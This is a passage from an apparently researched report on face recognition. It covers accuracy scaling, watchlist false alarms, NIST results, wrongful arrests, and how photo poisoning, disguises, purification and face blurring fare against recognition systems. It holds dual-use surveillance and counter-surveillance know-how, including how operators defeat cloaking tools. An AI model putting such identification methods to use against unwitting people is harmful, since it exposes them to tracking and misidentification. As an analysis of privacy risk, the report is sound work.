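At 10%, the law is clearly more accurate than the exponential curve that NIST has used to forecast face recognition accuracy. That curve was off by 17.5 points on the machine-learning systems. At 0.1%, the law is not much better than a random guess between zero and the last measured value. Such guesses were off by about 29 to 35 points. The law is therefore useful for predicting ten times beyond the data, tolerable at a hundred times, and poor at a thousand.

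That is a reason for caution about the paper's forecast for the whole world population. Rocher and colleagues fitted the law to results for FaceNet, a Google face recognition model from the mid-2010s, on galleries of up to a million photos. With the fitted γ of 1.0, the law predicts that FaceNet would correctly identify 62% of all 7.53 billion people from a single photo each. That population is about 7,500 times larger than the largest gallery in the data, a much bigger extrapolation than in any of the tests. The slow decline in accuracy is believable, but 62% is a rough guess, and newer systems may do better. The law also predicts that a handful of browser settings, such as time zone, fonts and screen size, would correctly identify 75% of 4 billion devices.

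For writing style, by contrast, predicted accuracy drops quickly once there are more than a few hundred candidates. Rocher and colleagues fitted a γ of 0.33 using a study with at most 500 authors. They conclude that picking a commenter out of a small set of known forum members is a real risk, while picking one out of a whole country's internet users might work only for a few people with unusual styles or topics. This forecast is for one neural network trained on style, and accuracy may decline more slowly for methods that use what people write about.

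An average like κ can also hide differences between people. If κ is 5%, the technique still exposes one person in twenty, and if it is 99%, the 1% it misses may be the same people every time.

### False alarms in a crowd of a million

The scaling law assumes that the person is in the gallery, but most people who walk past a police camera are not on any watchlist. Suppose a million people pass, 1,000 of them are on the list, and the system finds 95% of those, or 950. If its false positive identification rate is 0.1%, it also flags 999 of the 999,000 others, so only 49% of the alerts are right. At a rate of 0.01%, it makes about 100 false alerts, and about 90% of all alerts are right.

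If the system never mistakes one person on the list for another, the precision formula from Lermen and colleagues loses a term and becomes

Precision = πR ÷ (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is now the share of passers-by who are on the list. Finding more of the listed people barely helps. With recall (R) at 100% and the false positive rate (F) still at 0.1%, precision only rises from 49% to 50%. What counts is how F compares with π, as the same crowd of a million shows with fewer listed people in it:

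| Listed people in the crowd | F = 0.1% | F = 0.01% | F = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 9% | 49% | 90% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 49% |

A system has to make ten times fewer false matches to stay equally trustworthy when the people it seeks are ten times rarer.

Growing the watchlist also increases false matches, because the system compares each passer-by with everyone on it. Suppose each comparison has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match. With 1,000 people on the list, F, the chance of falsely flagging a passer-by, is about 0.1%. With a million people, F is about 63%, and the system flags most of the crowd.

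### How much shelter a crowd gives

A large crowd therefore protects people from weak systems without any effort on their part, but they have no control over that protection. If a developer cuts F from 0.1% to 0.01%, every operator who installs the new version can look for the same number of people in a crowd ten times larger without losing precision. The people in the crowd would probably not know that anything had changed.

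The protection a large crowd gives also depends on how much a wrong answer harms the identifying party. An advertiser can tolerate being wrong half the time. A police force that stops 999 innocent people to find 950 suspects may face complaints but might still consider the stops worthwhile.

Someone trying to identify a particular person often needs to search only a small part of the crowd. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2019), in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off*, studied travel records for 15.2 million transport cards that the Australian state of Victoria had given to a data science competition. The records had no names, but they showed each card's type, and only 424 were passes for state politicians. Only two of those passes had been used at Rosanna station, near one politician's office, and one of them showed regular trips into the city. The politician often tweeted about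 his train journeys, and all 18 tweets the researchers checked matched the card. He later agreed to be used as an example.

Three of his tweets, giving a rough time and place, were enough to pick his card out of all 15.2 million, even without the card type. Finding him this way required a searcher who already had him in mind. Naming all the other cardholders would require comparable clues about each of them, so the number of people who post such clues in public matters more than the size of the dataset.

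## How accurate is face recognition, and who can use it?

Unlike the politician's tweets, a photo of a face lets a searcher who has no idea who the person is compare them with millions of people at once. NIST measures how well this works in its one-to-many Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE 1:N). Companies submit software, and NIST runs it on photos it keeps secret from them, with galleries of up to 12 million people.

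The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had ranked first in searches of 12 million mugshots. It also reported over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry at matching travelers to visa photos, but gave no error rates. Its lead may not be large, since Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between vendors are narrowing. A month later, TrueSight Laboratories, a "mystery American developer", rose sharply on the same leaderboard, as Singal (2026) reported in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*. If an obscure newcomer can compete with established suppliers, a buyer whom one vendor turns away can probably find another.

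For actual error rates, Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's summary of NIST results from March 2023, is dated but detailed. These are the shares of people the software missed when the false positive identification rate was 0.3%:

| Photo searched, and gallery | People in gallery | Best algorithm | Neurotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot, against mugshots | 12 million | 0.12% | 0.65% |
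| Border camera and visa photos | 1.6 million | 0.16% | 0.72% |
| Cheap webcam, against mugshots | 1.6 million | 0.65% | 1.82% |
| Border photos ten or more years apart | 1.6 million | 1.23% | 6.82% |
| Immigration kiosk, against visa photos | 1.6 million | 4.77% | 24.12% |
| Side view, against mugshots | 1.6 million | 5.89% | 16.00% |

The best software's miss rate on mugshots was 0.10% with 1.6 million people in the gallery and 0.12% with 12 million. The angle of the face mattered far more than gallery size. The kiosk camera sits above a touchscreen, so it photographs people looking down and cuts off part of some tall and short people's faces. The choice of software also matters a lot. Neurotechnology's software ranked in the top 4% on mugshots but missed about a quarter of the people at the kiosk.

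Face recognition has improved quickly. Software from Rank One Computing, an American firm now called ROC, missed 31% of people in 2018 and under 0.3% in 2023 when searching a gallery of 1.6 million people at a false alarm rate of 1% (Grother, Ngan and Watson, *NIST Symposium*). Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, compares two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but two from 2024 and 2025 matched them with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. So a photo that no software could match when its owner posted it may become identifiable years later.

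Grother also put his own 2004 portrait in a gallery of 12 million and searched for it with ten algorithms. Searches with seven other photos of him, including one in full profile and one taken 17 years later, returned the portrait as the top match with a high score. Of three harder photos, one gave a weak top match, one gave a match in 15th place from a single algorithm, and one gave no match in the top 50. He concludes that a search with a recent leading algorithm succeeds "100% of the time" if the person is in the gallery, the stored photo is recent enough, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is reasonable.

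How recent a stored photo needs to be depends on the person's age. In a NIST test on 1.6 million travelers, Clearview AI's 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photo was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Face recognition software is most accurate for people between 30 and 60.

### Who gets the false matches

Miss rates differ somewhat between groups. Grother and colleagues report that one competitive American algorithm's miss rate in one-to-one comparisons varied about threefold by country of birth, though the highest rate was still only 0.54%. They attribute much of the difference to photography, because many cameras underexpose dark skin.

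False matches vary far more. In one set of search results from Grother, the false positive identification rate was 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men, with the same threshold for everyone. The gap appears even with excellent photos, so better photos would not close it. Grother and colleagues hold developers responsible, whose software makes more false matches within ethnic groups whose members it has not learned to tell apart. Some Chinese-developed algorithms have their lowest false match rates on East Asian faces. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the disparities remained in NIST's one-to-one test in September 2026.

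An operator can set the match threshold to suit the worst-affected group, but the system then misses more people in every group. Being easily confused with others also protects people poorly, because it makes them slightly harder to single out but much more likely to be stopped in someone else's place.

### Cameras in the street

People walking past a camera turn their heads, move, and may be far away, and the equipment often compresses the footage. On the other hand, video gives the software many frames to choose from. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compare the best software of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage of volunteers, travelers and celebrities:

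| Footage | People in gallery | Missed, 2015 | Missed, 2024 | False matches allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% | 1 |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% | 1 |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% | 10 |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% | 200 |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% | 10 |
| News video | 935 | 62% | 20% | 100 |

The galleries are tiny compared with the 12 million mugshots, and the arena result allowed 200 false matches against a gallery of 480 people. News video remains hard because celebrities rarely face the camera and their gallery photos are no better. Distance still gives people some protection. With a long lens and cooperative volunteers, the software could recognise faces at 300 meters even through turbulent air, but accuracy fell sharply from 650 meters.

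Grother shows that two different people's faces can score as a strong match when one of the images is only 32 by 24 pixels, because the software still returns a score when it has little information to compare. Blurry footage can therefore cause the software to identify the wrong person as well as miss the right one.

Police results from London look much better than these warnings suggest. The Metropolitan Police park vans with cameras in busy places and compare passing faces with a watchlist. This led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The force counted ten false alerts in more than three million scanned faces, a rate of 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Officers spoke briefly to six of the ten people and did not stop the other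 four, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. In the borough of Croydon, 470,000 scans over six months led to 173 arrests and one reported misidentification, according to the OECD's *London Police's AI Facial Recognition Leads to 173 Arrests, Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026).

The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Watchlists also include people the police only want to check, such as sex offenders under court restrictions. If the group is right, there were probably more than 1,900 alerts in the year, and over 99% of them identified the right person. Few people in a crowd are on a watchlist, so precision that high is possible only with very few false alerts.

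The police cannot count the listed people who walked past without an alert, so nobody can work out recall from these figures. The force also picks the location, the cameras and the watchlist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes accuracy as much lower and harder to measure on surveillance images in general than in cooperative settings.

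Eight of the ten false alerts in London involved Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the share of Black people in the crowd. If the software were equally likely to misidentify anyone, the chance of eight or more of the ten errors involving Black people would be below 5% unless they made up at least about half the crowd. Black people are about 13.5% of Londoners, though their share near the vans may have been much higher.

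### Who can search

Governments have the best galleries because they can require people to supply photos. IDEMIA Public Security alone counts 600 government, state and federal agencies as customers. Cameras at US departure gates send images to a single matching service, which checks who is boarding and records that they have left the country, according to Grother and colleagues. In 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that US immigration officers had a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that lets them photograph someone in the street and search government records for the face.

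Clearview AI built its gallery without any such power. Its software copied photos from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and a vast number of other websites without asking the people in them. It also saved the address of the page where each photo appeared. The company had about three billion images when *The New York Times* exposed it in January 2020, and it has since advertised more than 50 billion. The number of people in those photos must be much smaller. Clearview sells mainly to police and other government agencies. A match leads to a web page, which may show the person's name, friends and workplace even if no government has ever photographed them.

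The public has similar tools. PimEyes, one of several face search sites that Grother lists, charged about $30 a month in 2022 to search its own collection of web photos. Its rules allow users to search only for themselves, but this is hard to enforce because the site receives only a picture. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's camera glasses to a public face search site and a language model, and showed strangers' names appearing on a phone soon after the students met them. They did not release the code, but all the parts were already for sale, so the demonstration mostly showed how little work it took to combine them.

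People also use these tools on officials. In 2025 the artist Kyle McDonald launched a website that compares a photo of a Los Angeles police officer with roughly 9,000 headshots, which the city had released under public records law. A gallery that small is easy to search, but it includes only city officers, so the site could misidentify a sheriff's deputy or federal agent as one of them. Many US immigration agents wore masks during arrests that year, which their agency defended as protection against people who would publish their names.

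Police still have a large advantage over the public in face recognition. A police department can search mugshots and, in many states, driver's license photos, while the public can search only photos that somebody has put online. One disadvantage for officers is that their work puts them in front of people who have cameras and a reason to learn their names.

### How the wrong person gets arrested

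In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. A face recognition search using a grainy still from the shop's camera had returned his driver's license photo. A security contractor, who had seen only the footage, then picked him out of a set of six photos. This was not independent evidence, because the software had selected Williams from a huge gallery for his resemblance to the man in the still, and anyone comparing the two pictures was likely to see the same resemblance.

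Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019 for a shoplifting and escape that happened while he was some 30 miles away. NIST later put his photo in a gallery of 12 million and searched it with the actual suspect's photo. Five algorithms ranked Parks first, each with a weak score. A police force that checked its result with another company's software might easily have received the same wrong name.

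A weak score is a reason for caution, but correct matches often have weak scores too. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too low to distinguish from a false match, so a human had to decide. But Grother reports that trained examiners vary widely in accuracy, and that algorithms are far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, rushed or untrained. People do better with faces they know well, and sometimes at ruling out a match from a small detail.

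The operator can also undo the protection a threshold gives. In Grother's illustration of Clearview's system, a search returns nothing at a threshold of 45. The investigator may then lower the threshold to 42, get two leads, compare them by eye and check them against other facts of the case. This is reasonable if the checking is thorough, but otherwise an investigator who wants a name can keep lowering the threshold until one appears.

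Shops make the same mistakes with less scrutiny. According to Hom and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission found that the drugstore chain Rite Aid's face recognition system had generated thousands of false matches.

### The price of a search and the price of staying out

Once a gallery exists, searching it costs almost nothing. ROC (2025) reports that its software searched 12 million records in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware. If the search used a hundred processor cores, each rented at five cents an hour, it would cost about a fifth of a cent.

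Processing the photos for a gallery is also cheap. NIST's video test allowed software 1.5 seconds to turn a still photo into an embedding. At that speed and the same rent, processing a billion photos would cost about $21,000. Collecting and storing them would add a lot to this, and so would software licenses. Switching to better software means processing every photo again, since one program cannot use another's embeddings, but at these prices that is a minor obstacle. Staff are the main expense, because someone has to check the candidates. In London, officers also had to stand by the van while about 3,100 faces went past for each arrest.

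To stay out of every gallery, a person would have to give up far more than this, mostly things other than money. They would have to go without a passport and a driver's license, and so without most foreign travel and driving. They would have to avoid arrest, even a mistaken one, because mugshots also go into galleries. They would need a job that never put staff photos online. They would also depend on everyone around them not to post photos of them, since Grother lists weddings and conferences among the places where face photos are easy to find, and a single photo posted by a cousin with their name beside it is enough to defeat all these efforts.

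Asking for removal is more realistic. PimEyes accepts such requests from anyone, and Clearview accepts them from residents of some US states. Both need a photo of the person's face to recognise them and keep them out of results, so the person has to trust the company they are trying to escape. They would also have to repeat the request whenever a new site opened, and they could not check whether police forces or foreign governments had their face on file.

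## Can altered photos or disguises defeat face recognition?

Almost nobody can stay out of every face recognition gallery, so some people try to make pictures of themselves useless to whoever collects them. They can alter a photo before posting it, wear something that confuses the software, or remove the face from the picture. How long these methods work depends largely on whether the person hiding or the person trying to identify them has to act first.

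### How small changes mislead the software

An adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change to an image that makes software misread it. To alter a portrait of Alice, for example, a program runs it through a face recognition network to get its embedding. The program then works out whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would move the embedding away from its starting point. It adjusts all the pixels accordingly, runs the new picture through the network, and repeats the process, often hundreds of times. No pixel changes much, but the effects of thousands of small changes on the embedding add up.

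The program also has a budget for how much it may change the picture. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) writes the problem as

maximize D(f(x + Δx), f(x)), subject to ‖Δx‖ ≤ ε

where x is the photo, Δx the change, f(x) the photo's embedding, D the distance between two embeddings, and ε the budget.

Alice can do this calculation directly only on a network she has a copy of, and she doesn't have Clearview's. So she uses a public network as a stand-in, or surrogate, and hopes the change misleads other networks too. It often does, because networks that do the same job tend to share weaknesses. Researchers call this transfer, and most tools for altering photos depend on it.

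### Poisoning the gallery

The best-known tool is Fawkes, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2020 and which people had downloaded 500,000 times by the following April. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, wanted to protect people from companies that collect photos from the web. Their program first looks through a public set of faces for a stranger whose embeddings are very unlike Alice's. For each of her photos, x, it picks a photo of that stranger, x_T, and searches for a change δ, which they call a cloak:

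minimize D(f(x_T), f(x + δ)), subject to |δ| < ρ

Here ρ limits the visible distortion, so Alice's friends still recognize her in the cloaked photo, but the photo's embedding lies near the stranger's. An operator who builds a gallery from such photos stores her name with the wrong embeddings. When a street camera later films her real face, the closest entry in the gallery belongs to somebody else.

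Shan and colleagues tested cloaking on 82 photos of one co-author. They cloaked 50 and uploaded them to the face recognition services of Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++, then searched with the 32 unaltered photos. When they used the stronger of their two kinds of cloak, none of the services recognized the co-author in any of the 32.

A larger test went much worse for Fawkes. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, used photos of 530 celebrities and altered the gallery photos of 100 of them, with Fawkes at its strongest setting or with their own tool, LowKey. For Amazon they added a million photos of other people. These are the shares of searches that found the right person:

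| Service, and where the right person ranked | Unaltered gallery photos | Altered with Fawkes | Altered with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first place | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, first place | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes would make little difference to an investigator who looks through 50 candidates. Cherepanova and colleagues blame its design and its tests. It was designed for operators who train a model on each person's photos, but large systems usually just look for the nearest embedding. Its tests on commercial services also used a gallery of only 50 pictures. Their own tool, LowKey, alters a photo to move its embedding as far as possible from the original on four surrogate networks at once, and checks that the effect survives blurring.

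### The poisoning game

LowKey's figures measure how well it worked against the services of early 2021, but the altered photos stay online for years. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, 2021) argue that this makes the whole approach hopeless. They model the contest as two games.

The static game has one round. A user alters their photos and gives them, correctly labelled, to an operator, who trains a system on them. The operator then tests the system on a new, unaltered photo of the user. The user wins if the system gets the name wrong and the altered photos still look close to the originals. Both Fawkes and LowKey were built to win this game.

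The dynamic game repeats the contest, and this makes it closer to real life. In every round, the user posts new photos, perhaps altered with a better tool, and the operator adds them to its collection. Both sides may change their methods, but the user cannot change photos the operator has already copied. If the operator finds a method in round ten that resists every tool people had used through round six, it can build its gallery from photos posted through round six and ignore the rest. Faces change slowly, and software can match pictures of someone at 20 and at 30, so the old photos are enough to identify the person.

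An altered photo protects the user only if the alteration defeats every face recognition method the operator ever tries, including those developed after the photo was altered. If each new generation of software had an independent 20% chance of recognizing the face despite the alteration, the chance of at least one of ten generations succeeding would be 89%.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two ways for an operator to use this advantage. They took over 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities and treated 70% of each person's photos as pictures posted online. They altered all of one celebrity's posted photos and left everyone else's unchanged. The software then labeled each of that celebrity's remaining, unaltered photos with the name attached to the nearest embedding in the gallery. The researchers repeated this with 20 different celebrities and averaged the error rates.

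The operator's quicker option is to train its model to recognize altered photos. Fawkes and LowKey have to be public to be useful, so the operator can run them too. In a test reported in ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, researchers used the tools to alter photos of 265 celebrities. They then trained WebFace, an existing face recognition network, for 500 more steps on the altered and unaltered versions together, so that it learned to treat both as the same person. Before this training, WebFace's error rate was 55–77% when celebrities outside the 265 used the tools, compared with 8% for people who had altered nothing. Afterwards it was 5–8% for everyone.

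An operator can also train a detector to spot altered photos. After training on pictures of 25 people, one detector caught 99.8% of the altered photos of 20 other people, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered. The operator can then discard the altered photos if it has clean ones of the same person. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also worry that the police might take an interest in anyone who uses a tool to alter their photos.

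The lazier option is to wait for better networks, which other people are developing anyway. The researchers tried the tools on several networks that nobody had trained to resist them:

| Network | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | LowKey (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Protects | Protects | Protects |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | Fails | Protects | Protects |
| Celeb1M | Fails | Protects (100% error) | Protects |
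| MagFace (March 2021) | Fails | Fails | Protects |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | Fails | Fails | Fails (16% error) |

The original Fawkes protected people only against WebFace, the network its developers had used as a stand-in for other face recognition systems. OpenAI published CLIP, a general image model, in the same month that LowKey came out. After researchers adapted CLIP to faces, it correctly identified 92% of unprotected people and 84% of LowKey users.

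To check whether this happens more widely, they altered ordinary photos of objects and animals to fool four networks from 2015. These networks had the right label among their five best guesses for 93% of the original photos and 0% of the altered ones. A network from December 2015 that they had not targeted had the right label among its five best guesses for 36% of the altered photos. The figure was 86% for a network from October 2020, which nobody had designed to resist these alterations.

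### Is an arms race really impossible?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that users cannot catch up by improving their tools, and their experiments support this. When a user altered half of their photos with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one, Celeb1M could still recognize the user from the old photos. Its error rate was 6%, compared with 100% when the user altered every photo with the new version. A single unaltered photo also weakened the protection badly.

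An operator can use a sturdier network that is slightly less accurate on everyone else without relying on it for every search. It can run its most accurate network first and turn to the sturdier one only when the best match is weak, which happened with fewer than 2% of unaltered photos. Users could respond by altering their photos to resemble a particular other user, to produce a confident wrong match. The operator can then check whether the matched gallery photo is altered and, if so, consult the sturdier network anyway.

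Perhaps the best reason to believe the argument is that these tools are supposed to leave a photo that friends still recognize. If friends can recognize Alice in it, whatever identifies her is still there, and better software can in principle find it. How quickly that will happen is less certain from the experiments, because they used neatly cropped photos of celebrities, and only a network that the researchers had prepared themselves defeated LowKey.

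The researchers concede one possible defense in a footnote. The adaptive operator succeeds because what its network learns from other people's altered photos also works on a given user's. That might no longer be true if each user's alterations depended on a secret random input. Existing tools did not do this, and the researchers call designing one that does an open problem. They add that it would not help against an operator who waits.

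Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, have since built something like it. Each user has a secret key that shapes the alteration and lets them restore the original. The protective program is trained against a second network that tries to undo its alterations. In a test on ten people, it prevented correct matches 96% of the time on average across eight recognition systems not used in its training. Zhang and colleagues say their results are evidence about the attacks they tried, not a general guarantee. An operator who ran the same program with thousands of its own keys and trained on the results would be a harder opponent.

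Cooperation between users might also help. Wenger and colleagues describe FoggySight, in which people alter their own photos to look like someone else, so that a search for that person returns many wrong candidates. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that an operator can use photos from before the first poisoning tools came out. Most adults have some of those online, so even a perfect tool would come too late to protect them.

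Poisoning photos could still help in two situations, though neither applies to most people. First, if a law or storage costs led an operator to keep only the embeddings, it could not run better software on the old photos later. But reprocessing costs little, so operators have a strong reason to keep the originals. Second, someone who needs to stay unnamed for three months, until a trial or an election is over, may not mind if software identifies them two years later. But they would need to know that the operator has not already adapted, and they have no way to check.

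A post on ICLR Blogposts mostly agrees with the paper, but notes that the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept so final a conclusion, and still supports a technical stopgap until the law catches up. Wenger and colleagues, who developed Fawkes, have also become more cautious. Their later survey found that no existing tool gives lasting protection. It mentions a person whom Clearview identified from one photo that showed their face faintly in a mirror.

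### Disguises in front of the camera

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a disguise worn in front of a camera reverses the order of moves. The operator has already chosen its software, so the person can choose a disguise to suit it. Old photos in the gallery don't matter either, since the disguise changes only the new picture.

This advantage exists only for someone who can find out what the software does, and most operators don't let strangers test their systems. Wenger and colleagues counted 30 proposed tools of all kinds against face recognition. Seven assumed full access to the operator's system, and developers had tried only 12 on a system in real use. Shan and colleagues add that any operator may defeat disguises by updating its software. An operator that keeps the footage also gets the last move again, since a marcher whose disguise works today could be identified if someone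 searches the recording in five years.

*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, lists many disguises that researchers have tried, including patterned glasses, stickers for hats, make-up and fabric masks with a printed perturbation. Unlike a digital pattern, a printed one has to work despite changing light, a camera's color errors and bending of the sticker. Glasses also cover little of the face, so designers moved on to larger patches.

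Face paint covers more of the face, and anyone can apply it. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) used a program to search for a single pattern of stripes or chevrons that would best disrupt face recognition on every face. In simulation, chevrons designed against FaceNet cut that network's accuracy to 0.6%. With the same pattern, accuracy was 36% for a newer network, TransFace, and 58% for another, IResNet50. Limiting the program to a fixed set of colors raised the accuracies to 4%, 71% and 83%.

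After simulating the effect of face paint on recognition networks, researchers painted three patterns on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photos. The simulation had overstated the effect, though it mostly ranked the patterns and networks in the right order. The paint worked well against older types of network but had mixed results on newer ones. People in the street would also notice someone with chevrons painted on their face.

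Ordinary masks show how fast developers can respond. In July 2020 NIST drew masks digitally onto photos and tested how well software written before the pandemic could match pairs of pictures. The best algorithms missed about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% with them, while many otherwise competent ones missed 20% to 50% of masked people. By the end of that year, some developers had cut their errors on masked faces up to tenfold. They had a strong reason to fix the problem because their customers' passengers and employees were all wearing masks. A rare disguise may work for longer because developers have little reason to counter it.

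People can also keep their faces away from the lens without knowing how the software works. In late 2020 a Chinese artist used a map of street cameras to guide people past them, telling them how to hold their heads and bodies. This works only where someone has mapped every camera.

### DiffProtect and the photo-cleaning programs

In December 2025, Biometric Update's *A new kind of digital camouflage emerges from DARPA AI research* described DiffProtect, a tool partly funded by the US military's research agency, DARPA, as a possible turning point. Liu, Lau and Chellappa (2023) had set out the idea two and a half years earlier in *DiffProtect*, and the article appeared after the work was published in a journal.

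DiffProtect alters portraits with a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators. It splits a portrait into one code for the general look of the face and another for fine detail. It then changes only the first code, in up to 50 small steps, until face recognition software rates the rebuilt face as similar to a chosen other person. The resulting portrait has a slightly different expression or eye shape but no speckled noise.

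Liu and colleagues counted a success whenever an altered photo matched the chosen person's. Depending on the face recognition network, DiffProtect succeeded with 60% to 78% of photos in one collection of portraits and 53% to 58% in another, compared with 42% to 60% and 30% to 33% for the best earlier tool. Adding a regulator that keeps the face closer to the original lowered DiffProtect's highest success rate from 78% to 68%, so users have to give up some likeness for more protection.

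These figures are weaker evidence about anonymity than the coverage suggests. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so loosely that 1% of strangers would match, which in a gallery of 12 million means 120,000 people. Their success rate shows how often an altered photo matched the other person, but not whether it still matched its owner, so an operator could find both. In the 2023 paper, Face++ gave the altered photos and the chosen person an average similarity score of 63 out of 100 for one collection and 58 for the other. Those scores are better than rival tools achieved, but they hardly show commercial services misidentifying the photos with high confidence, as Biometric Update reported.

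DiffProtect is also slow, and Biometric Update calls it impractical for ordinary consumers even in a version that takes half the time. Its makers class it as evasion because it aims to fool the software when someone runs a search. But a posted portrait, like a poisoned one, stays the same. A stranger who copies Alice's dating profile photo can search with it today and again after every software upgrade.

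Operators can attack such photos with a method called purification, which *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) explains. A program adds enough random noise to an altered photo to hide the calculated changes, and a diffusion model then removes the noise. The model has learned what clean photos look like, so it tends to remove the changes too. The operator doesn't need to know which tool Alice used.

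Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cleaning greatly weakened Chameleon, a recent cloaking tool, and that a program trained to reverse the cloak weakened it even more. Two studies found similar weaknesses in protections against AI image tools. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026), common image processing disabled protections against face editing. *Fragile by Design* (2025) tested protections meant to stop an image generator from learning a person's face, and found that the generator could reproduce the person after the photos were filtered or purified.

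Some newer protections hold up better. DiffProtect lost less to purification than its rivals because it changes features such as eye shape, which a program can't remove as noise. *AEGIS* (2025) tested its protection for 3D models of people's heads against 49 kinds of processing. The standard version still produced no matches after two neural cleaning programs. But an operator who keeps the file can wait for a new method that might defeat the protection.

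### Blurred, covered and replaced faces

Waiting for better recognition software works because the face is still in the picture. Removing the face leaves later software no face to recognize, but blurring often removes only part of it.

People sometimes recover a hidden face exactly. Almost 20 years ago, a criminal posted photos of himself with his face twisted into a spiral. Hany Farid, an expert on image forensics, says that investigators reversed the spiral with the same Photoshop tool that had made it, and arrested him. That was possible because a spiral mostly moves pixels around without destroying them. Farid told the story to shirin anlen, of the human rights video group WITNESS, and Gabi Ivens, of Human Rights Watch, for their 2026 article *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?*

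An ordinary blur averages neighboring pixels, and pixelation replaces each block of pixels with its average color. Many different faces can produce the same blurred image, so no program can reliably determine which face was the original. A generative model trained to produce faces fills in a likely one. When anlen and Ivens ran a published photo of two children with blurred faces through commercial AI tools, the tools produced plausible faces. They accept that these may not be the children's real faces, and they did not measure how closely they matched. Their test therefore does not establish their claim that blurring has been cracked, or is about to be.

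A blurred face can still reveal a lot about a person. Even an incorrect reconstruction may show their approximate age, sex and ethnicity. Someone with a gallery of identified photos doesn't need to restore the face, because they can blur every gallery photo in the same way and look for the closest match. A face reduced to 8 by 8 grey squares, with 256 possible shades each, can hold up to 512 bits, far more than the 33 or so that could single out one person. Most of the 512 describe things like lighting and the angle of the head, but some may describe the face. The danger is greatest when there are few candidates, such as the 20 people who work in one office.

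Using AI to fill in a covered face can also lead to the wrong person being identified. In January 2026, after a US immigration agent shot and killed a woman, internet users gave AI tools a picture of the agent's partly covered face and got back a complete one. The picture contained no information about the covered part, so the software had to invent it. A search for such a face in a large gallery will still return a closest match, which may well be a stranger who resembles the invented face.

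Covering a face with a solid block of color is safer than blurring it. Every expert whom anlen and Ivens consulted told them that nobody could promise a blur would stay irreversible, and the experts' most consistent advice was to cover faces completely. Human Rights Watch changed its filming in 2024 so that people who need anonymity look away from the camera or appear only as shadows. Hiding the face completely makes a picture feel colder, because readers respond to faces, even blurred ones.

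Replacing the face keeps more of that human presence. In *Controllable Localized Face Anonymization Via Diffusion Inpainting* (2025), a diffusion model redraws a chosen area of the face, guided by a picture of an invented person. Such methods can hide a person's identity very well. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) tests several of them against three recognition networks. The networks matched 91% to 99.6% of the original photos, but only 0.1% to 1.7% after three earlier methods had replaced the faces.

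Those methods are designed to be reversible, and with the best of them the restored faces match the real person again, so the altered photo, or something stored with it, still contains the identity. Some replacements may also leak it by accident. *HYDRO* (2026) addresses attacks that reconstruct the original from a replaced face. It adds random noise to the new face and has a diffusion model clean it up, so that an attacker would need the exact noise to work backwards. The noise reduces image quality somewhat.

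A publisher can also replace the face and then blur it, so that anyone who removes the blur finds the substitute. When anlen and Ivens tried this on footage of a child crying in an ambulance, the software drew an older man who seemed to be screaming in pain. Human rights groups have good reason to hesitate before using such a picture as evidence.

Removing a face from a photo also protects only the edited copies, not the original file, a friend's photo of the same event or a passport gallery. Ivens and anlen warn that posture, gait, scars, tattoos, clothing and the building in the background can all identify someone whose face has been removed.

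## Can people be identified by gait, body shape or radio signals?

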